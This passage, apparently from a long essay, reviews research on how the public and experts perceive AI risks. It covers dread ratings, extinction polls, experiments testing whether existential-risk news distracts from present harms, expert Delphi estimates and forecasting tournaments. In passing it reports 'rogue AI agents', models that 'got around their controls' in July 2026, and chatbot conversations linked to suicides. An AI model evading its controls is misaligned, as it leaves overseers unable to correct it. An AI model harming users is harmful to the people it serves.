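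The size of the effect is uncertain. *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, by Su, Tran and colleagues, analyzed the same three months more systematically and found no significant nationwide increase in miles driven or deaths. It did find a regional effect, which it linked to stress among people who lived closer to the attacks. Other researchers, using the trend from earlier in 2001 as their baseline, estimated 1,018 additional deaths, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure of 353. The results can differ this much because around 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. An extra 353 deaths in three months is an increase of only about 3%, so the estimate depends heavily on how many deaths one would have expected without the attacks.

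Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) responded by comparing states and found that traffic deaths rose more where driving had risen more. Living near New York City explained part of the increase in driving, but the opportunity to drive, measured by highway miles and car registrations per inhabitant, explained more. The comparison makes it harder to attribute the deaths to stress alone. It may also help explain why, as the Max Planck Society's *More traffic deaths in wake of 9/11* (2012) notes, Spanish driving habits did not change in the same way after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

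None of these studies measured dread. Some travelers may have driven because they dreaded another hijacking, but others may have wanted to avoid long lines at airport security or reasonably concluded that flying had become more dangerous. The most cautious conclusion is that a shocking event can push people from a safer option to a more dangerous one if that one is easily available.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a hospital stops using software that reads scans after one horrifying error, and goes back to doctors who miss more tumors. More patients could die as a result, but nobody would connect these deaths from ordinary illness to the decision. Somebody who fears extinction, however, has no equivalent of driving, since a person who gives up chatbots is no safer from a catastrophe than anyone else. Any harmful mistakes caused by that dread would therefore come from governments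 and companies.

### How well the two factors hold up

Averaging ratings across participants makes the psychometric results look neater than they are. If one person dreads vaccines and another dreads handguns, the average largely hides their differences and reflects what most participants share. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that this probably exaggerates how consistent each person's judgments are. Their participants agreed only moderately about which hazards were riskiest (0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less than the League members had in 1978 (0.50).

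In the Basel Risk Norms, nine average ratings explained 82% of the differences between hazards. In the Italian survey, dread explained only about 22% of the differences between people in how risky they considered AI (a correlation of 0.47). The two figures measure different things, and the second uses one factor instead of nine ratings. But an argument about why one person fears AI and another doesn't has to rest on the second kind of figure, which is much lower here.

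The factors also change from one study to the next. The table shows how strongly four qualities correlated with each factor in the two American studies, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means hazards with more of the quality scored higher on the factor.

| Quality | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
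| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Causes gut-level dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

In 1978, involuntary and uncontrollable hazards scored high on the unknown factor, and the rating for dread was tied slightly more closely to that factor than to the one now called dread. By 2013, lack of control was firmly part of the dread factor, and involuntariness was split between the two factors. Both samples were too small to show whether people had changed or the results differed by chance.

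The same problem appears in larger and newer datasets. Hussain and colleagues found that a single component accounted for most of the variation across their 1,004 hazards, and that this component was related to a hazard being new or unknown at least as strongly as the second component was. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analyzed American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatality and dread grouped together for all four, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

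Control and consent are thus the least settled part of dread, which matters for AI because both camps care a lot about them. People who object that companies are gambling with everyone's lives may be expressing a view about consent that has little to do with fear.

### Dread as an expression of values

Slovic has long argued that laypeople's judgments of risk reflect more than poor estimates of deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, described the public's idea of risk as much richer than that of most technical experts. Experts count deaths, while laypeople also consider whether the victims agreed to the risk, whether they can protect themselves and whether someone else benefits. In his 1987 review, Slovic called these legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out. A skier and a family living beside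 a chemical plant may face the same chance of death, but only the skier chose it, so a society can reasonably hold the plant to a stricter standard.

The results from 1979 support this argument. Experts who agree that nuclear power is involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but leave both qualities out of their risk ratings, are defining risk more narrowly than laypeople, not drawing on better information about those qualities.

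Treating every high rating as an expression of values has two problems. First, some ratings rest on factual beliefs, which can be wrong. A person who expects a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people has made a prediction, and a commitment to fairness doesn't make it more accurate. Second, the instructions told participants to judge the risk of *dying*. Someone who gave nuclear power a high number because nobody had asked the neighbors for permission was answering a different question. Even if the objection was sound, the number could be misleading, particularly if a government used it to predict deaths.

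A practical solution is for a regulator to first estimate how many people a technology is likely to harm, and then decide separately and openly how much extra protection people deserve when they have not consented to the risk. A citizen could then say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is small but that no company has the right to impose it. Someone could also object to an unfair hiring program without having to prove that it harms more people than seasonal flu.

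Slovic's argument supports both camps about equally. Extinction would be the most extreme violation of consent possible, since a few companies would have taken the risk on behalf of eight billion people. But a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake did not consent either, and neither did an applicant rejected by a program. Both violations have already happened, so people can object to them without estimating a probability.

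### Which present harms score high on dread?

The Italian survey did not ask about most of the AI harms in the news, so the table applies the qualities in the dread factor to several of them. The entries are judgments based on what each harm involves, and a survey might give different results.

| Harm | Involuntary | Beyond the victim's control | Fatal | Many victims at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
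| Psychiatric crisis or suicide after chatbot use | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Usually not |
| Biased hiring or benefits software | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Yes, but few notice |
| AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

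The hospital attack comes closest to the full pattern. It resembles malware, which had the highest dread score of the seven hazards in the Italian survey. Fraud with a cloned voice is a form of identity theft, which also scored higher on dread than generative AI. For these workers, familiar crimes that AI makes easier were at least as dreadful as AI in general, so dread does not always favor catastrophic risk over present harms.

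Discrimination probably scores lowest. It seldom kills anyone, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell that a program was unfair. That makes the harm delayed, unobservable and unknown to the people exposed. In the 2013 study, these qualities were associated with *lower* perceived risk.

This is partly because Fischhoff and colleagues designed the scales for hazards that kill. Two of the nine measure how many people die at once and how likely an accident is to be fatal, and none measures humiliation, lost income or the chance to appeal. People rating a hiring program on these scales would have to score it low on severity, even if it had kept them out of work for a year.

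## Surveys and survey experiments on AI risks

Opinion polls avoid this problem because pollsters can ask how any harm, including lost jobs and misinformation, compares with extinction.

### Concern about extinction and its rank among other problems

At the end of September 2026, after months of news about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Human misuse came first, by 52% to 33%. (This choice does not quite match the dispute between the two camps, since a terrorist who used AI to design a virus could also cause a catastrophe.)

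In an early 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development.

The gap is widest when people have to name their top issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

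| Poll | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse | 33% |
| Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Jain | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |

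Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Someone who sees only a slight chance of extinction can still be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but far fewer people will call extinction likely. The polls also took place months apart.

In The Argument's figures, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone made almost no difference to whether people ranked it as a top issue. Most of the voters who ranked it that high must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

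Scope insensitivity could produce this result, and could also help explain why Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study set a threshold of about 30% for making extinction the top priority. But there are more reasonable explanations. Voters may name the issues on which they expect the next government to act, expect extinction only in the distant future, or see no difference between the candidates on AI. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, but its result, like the 30% threshold, is evidence against probability neglect.

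AI can rank near the top when a survey asks a different question. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reports a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying. Presumably few of the respondents would trade a parent's health for slower AI development. Asking how much something frightens people is different from asking what the government should deal with first.

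General attitudes toward AI depend less on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% think AI is developing too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. People could give either of these last two answers whether they worry about present harms or about catastrophe.

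Concern about extinction has also become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same break-ins and resignations, so memorable events alone cannot explain the difference. Availability might still contribute if liberal media covered these events more. But people also take cues from politicians they trust, which would produce the same split even if no one judged the risk by how easily examples come to mind.

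### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, issued the 2023 statement on extinction. In a first survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked another 1,101 people whether they agreed and why, then sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count toward several reasons.

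| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason stems partly from the statement's wording, which names pandemics and nuclear war and so invites people to compare AI with them. Some respondents apparently read "alongside" as "equal to". A person who finds that comparison absurd may still want governments to do something about AI.

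Most of the comments that Rethink Priorities quotes weigh AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only a few mention a present harm of AI, such as governments using it against their own citizens. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%), often with climate change in mind.

Availability fits the "not yet" comments best. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Both judged future AI by the AI they knew, much as Kates's family judged future floods by the ones in its cellar. They were partly right, because the systems of 2023 could not have killed everyone. But neither gave a reason to think there will be time to prepare later. Rethink Priorities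 noticed this gap in many answers, though people who write only a sentence or two usually leave out most of their reasoning.

None of the four tendencies is needed to explain the belief that humans will always keep control. Several people argued that AI can only do what somebody programs it to do, or that people could just switch it off. These are factual claims, and the first is now harder to defend because OpenAI's models got around their controls in July 2026.

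Rethink Priorities warns that people often do not know what caused their opinions and may supply reasons afterward. Someone who dislikes alarming predictions might object to a statement about AI risk by writing "climate change is more urgent", but still object to it if climate change were solved.

### Which everyday failures people notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied harms much closer to daily life. In August 2025 they asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 scenarios, many of them based on real incidents. In one, the user asks Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. About half of the participants read only the setup and had to say what could go wrong. The others also learned what went wrong (here, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal that contained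 nuts) and judged how likely such an incident was in real life.

Those who had to guess mostly thought of bad answers. About 28% mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned hallucinations, or facts the chatbot had made up. Hardly anyone mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data, although both are common in public records of AI incidents.

Availability is a natural explanation, since users see wrong answers on the screen but not where the training data came from. The study's design probably contributed too. Li and colleagues point out that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people would imagine themselves committing fraud. The sample was also unusual, because 93% of participants used generative AI. The few non-users mentioned data collection more often, which may be one reason they avoid generative AI.

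Participants thought physical harm was less likely than other consequences. They may have had trouble imagining it, but their judgment matches the incident records, where physical harms are the rarest kind.

Concrete scenarios changed which harms people thought of. When Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact in general, people named job losses (13%), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). After reading a scenario, they also thought of injuries, legal trouble and lost money, and they considered most of these likely. In an earlier study of chatbot risks that used no scenarios, people considered most of the risks unlikely. This difference resembles the result of Carroll's election experiment, in which imagining an outcome made it seem more probable, but people may also have learned something new from the scenarios.

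None of the 12 types of failure in the study was a catastrophe, so it didn't measure how people weigh extinction. Its results suggest that users are more concerned about present harms they can see for themselves.

### The distraction hypothesis and the finite pool of worry

Loi and colleagues complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from concrete harms. One camp often makes this charge against the other, but researchers can also test it. The claim rests on the psychological idea of a finite pool of worry. On this view, people can only worry so much, so a new danger makes them worry less about old ones, even if those are as serious as before. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may worry less about climate change. If worry about AI works the same way, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about deepfakes and discrimination.

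Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, either about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read and not in its tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to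 three questions:

- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause this problem or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is it to happen within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it did happen?

Study 1 had only the capability question, which doesn't distinguish people who believe AI will kill everyone from people who believe it will be able to but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added the other two questions in Study 2.

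In Study 3, which asked about capability, likelihood and impact, people rated existential risks well below immediate ones on the first two. This is reasonable, since biased and misleading AI output already exists. It is much stranger that they thought an existential catastrophe, if it happened, would be about as significant as the immediate harms.

That looks like scope insensitivity, and it is the most direct sign of the bias in research on AI. But the scale may partly explain the result. It ran from 1 to 10, so a person who rated misinformation an 8 could rate extinction only two points higher. Asking how many times worse one outcome was than the other would avoid this ceiling.

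The next table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because, when researchers test many hypotheses, some will appear to be supported by chance. By convention, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
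| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the evidence for this comes from the ambiguous capability question. Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, six went up and one went down.

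The one decrease is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold. Study 3 did not replicate this result. Its estimates are more precise because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a drop in Britain.

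The increase for both kinds of harm in Study 1 is closer to what the affect heuristic predicts, which is that bad news about one danger makes the whole technology look worse. But the increase for immediate harms was weaker in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, so people were not just expressing one general feeling about AI.

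Polls over a longer period don't show any sign that worry about extinction distracts people from AI's other effects either. In 2025, YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March, and that the share very concerned about particular effects of AI had also risen slightly. So much else happened in those months, however, that both might have risen for unrelated reasons.

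These results are good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about individual opinion. But reading five headlines once is not equivalent to following the news for years. Rating scales also make it easy to express worry about everything, because a participant can give every harm a 10. And the published tests examine only how existential headlines affect concern about immediate harms. News about chatbot lawsuits might still distract people from the risk of extinction.

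The distraction hypothesis remains largely untested for institutions. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both containing future AI systems and auditing hiring software. These limits would exist even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited. To test whether distraction occurs at this level, researchers would have to measure something other than opinions. They could check, for example, whether newspapers publish fewer articles about AI discrimination in the weeks after a prominent warning about extinction, or whether legislators who hold hearings on catastrophic risk introduce fewer bills on fraud and deepfakes.

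### Which messages make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test that made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people were shown four messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

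Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often people's last choice than their first. Existential risk scored lowest overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

The researchers consider the existential danger real and want the public to press for laws against it, so the result was inconvenient for them. Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and engage more with dangers that relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this explanation holds for AI.

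They also appeal to availability. Focus groups kept returning to the deaths of two boys, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Google searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years and rose only when the press reported such suicides in late August 2025. Vivid cases clearly attracted attention, but an availability error would also require readers to overestimate how common such deaths are, which search data cannot show.

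Availability explains the success of the jobs theme less well, because much of the concern is about work that AI might take over in the future. Like concern about extinction, it is partly a forecast. But people can picture themselves losing a job and know how it would affect them. Their concern may reflect a bias toward the familiar or a sensible interest in their own income.

The scores of the two deadliest themes bear on scope insensitivity. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, so mass death does not automatically put people off. But each theme had only three messages, and wording can matter a great deal. A single message about AI as a misleading therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

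Scores of this kind are also purely relative, so they don't show how many people each message would persuade. And someone may find a message about jobs more compelling without being biased, because they think a petition could plausibly lead to retraining programs but doubt that any petition could stop a superintelligence.

The researchers hope that concern about present harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Suicides linked to chatbots could lead to requirements for independent audits, testing before release and clear liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. If so, the two camps would compete less for legislation than the distraction hypothesis assumes. The researchers concede that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

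### A lecture audience at Harvard

Longer arguments may change views about AI risk that short messages cannot. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

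Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody interferes with the companies. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was, because a median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People who had known little about the subject changed their answers most.

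| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was not typical of the public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 who came did not complete both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some may also have felt pressure to give higher numbers after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study.

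At least 36% of the audience put the risk below 40% before the talk and still agreed that it should be a global priority. They may have been neglecting probability, or may have reasoned that a 10% or 20% chance of losing everything is enough to make it one. Agreeing that something is one global priority among several is also a much weaker commitment than putting it first, and Coleman and colleagues' 30% threshold was for putting it first.

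Availability could explain why newcomers moved most, since an hour of discussing how AI might kill everyone makes it much easier to imagine. Ordinary learning would produce the same pattern, because people who already know an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, which fits either explanation. Having an equally skillful speaker argue to other newcomers that AI is safe could help separate the two. If these newcomers lowered their estimates by a similar amount, both groups would probably be responding to whichever story they had just heard. If they moved much less, the content of Soares's arguments would explain more of the first group's change.

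## Expert estimates and how the form of the question changes them

AI experts may avoid some of these errors. They know more about AI than a sample of voters does, and dread had almost no effect on risk experts' hazard ratings in 1979. But AI experts have no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, so they get little of the feedback that normally corrects a bias.

### Asking 272 experts about 24 risks

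Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then have the chance to revise. Anonymity makes it harder for people to simply defer to a famous colleague. The study had four steps:

1. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries said which of 24 AI risks they knew about. They estimated the severity of those risks only, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.
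2. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years.
3. They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safety measures, and again on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.
4. In October and November they saw the group's answers and could change their own. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the results.

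A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did other damage the researchers considered comparable, such as a global loss of privacy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
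| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as hacking, deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, and gave none less than a 5% chance even with pragmatic measures.

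The severity scores have a form of scope insensitivity built in, because each step up the scale adds one point regardless of how many more deaths it represents. "Substantial" covers 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" covers up to a million, and "catastrophic" covers anything above that. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 1,000 people, and another has a 20% chance of killing ten million and otherwise only injures people. The first scores 4. The second scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, although its expected loss is two million deaths. This may be why false information scores almost as high as weapons and cyberattacks, even though it is much less likely to cause a catastrophe. The probabilities are therefore a better guide than the severity ranking for comparing present harms with catastrophic risk.

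### Why no risk fell below 5%

The experts may simply believe that every one of these risks has at least a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. That belief would be less alarming than it sounds, because a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, and that is roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that annually. An expert could give every risk 5 points and still think that AI will never kill a million people.

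The averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts give a catastrophe no points and the tenth gives it 50, the average is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on this question, so a panel average of at least 5% does not mean that most members gave it at least 5%.

Another possibility is that the experts had trouble expressing small probabilities. Someone who sees a one in 10,000 chance that toxic content will cause a catastrophe would have to give it 0.01 of their 100 points. One expert called such an outcome unlikely within five years but kept "a small tail risk", and people who think in whole points will tend to enter a small risk as 1, 2 or 5. In 2005 the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen showed that people who divide 100% among listed categories tend toward equal shares. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20 points, which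 is close to what the panel gave the worst risks.

A rough check suggests the estimates are too high. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a combined probability and catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps design a bioweapon belongs in two of them. But the correlation would have to be strong to bring the total down to a figure most experts would defend if asked directly.

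Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments defined a catastrophe as the deaths of about 800 million people, so their forecasts do not contradict the Delphi figures. The forecasts do show how much estimates depend on the definition of a catastrophe. Surveys would be better if they asked about deaths and money separately and let respondents enter odds for very unlikely outcomes.

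### A risk that worried experts more than its score suggests

At the end, Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the panel chose it. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th, compared with 20th when ranked by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been especially salient, which would be a case of availability. The timing fits this explanation, since the first round began in September 2025, just after the press had reported several suicides linked to chatbots. They also suggest, at least as plausibly, that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including property damage and privacy, but not loneliness, dependence or mental illness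 short of physical injury. Different people also produced the two rankings, since only those who claimed to know about overreliance rated its severity. Comparing how specialists and non-specialists chose their top concerns would show whether the ranking came mainly from people who knew the subject through the news.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether experts would agree more if they had longer to argue. The 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. They could earn money by persuading others. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its estimates reflect what participants thought then.

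*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants gave more practical reasons in comments on the Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast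 and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details.

Poor discussion cannot be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them discuss it much more closely. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the outcome in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group initially put the risk at 25% and the skeptical group at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

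The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close on some questions. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at around 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large drop in well-being. So most of the skeptics could imagine a catastrophe but expected it to take much longer, which doesn't fit a simple availability explanation in which people doubt a catastrophe because they have failed to imagine it.

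### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
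| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. We would expect this error from people who judge future systems by the ones they know, but superforecasters may also have bet on slow change because that rule serves them well elsewhere. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change.

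The experts' advantage on AI doesn't establish that they were right about extinction. On green technology, experts were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected faster progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists in any technology expect it to progress quickly, and AI did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

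Even so, the AI results are evidence that AI is arriving sooner than people like the skeptics in the 22-person study expected. Any of those skeptics who considered AI dangerous but distant therefore have a reason to raise their estimates for this century. The results matter less to someone who expects very capable AI soon but thinks people will keep it under control.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

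The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" instead. They also saw ten example probabilities first, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president.

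The median answer for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. For AI it fell to 1 in 30 million, which is about 600,000 times lower than 2%. The table applies each median to the eight billion people now alive.

| Who answered, and how | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, percentage | 3% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 0.38% | 30 million |
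| Public, percentage | 2% | 160 million |
| Public, odds with examples | 1 in 30 million | 267 |

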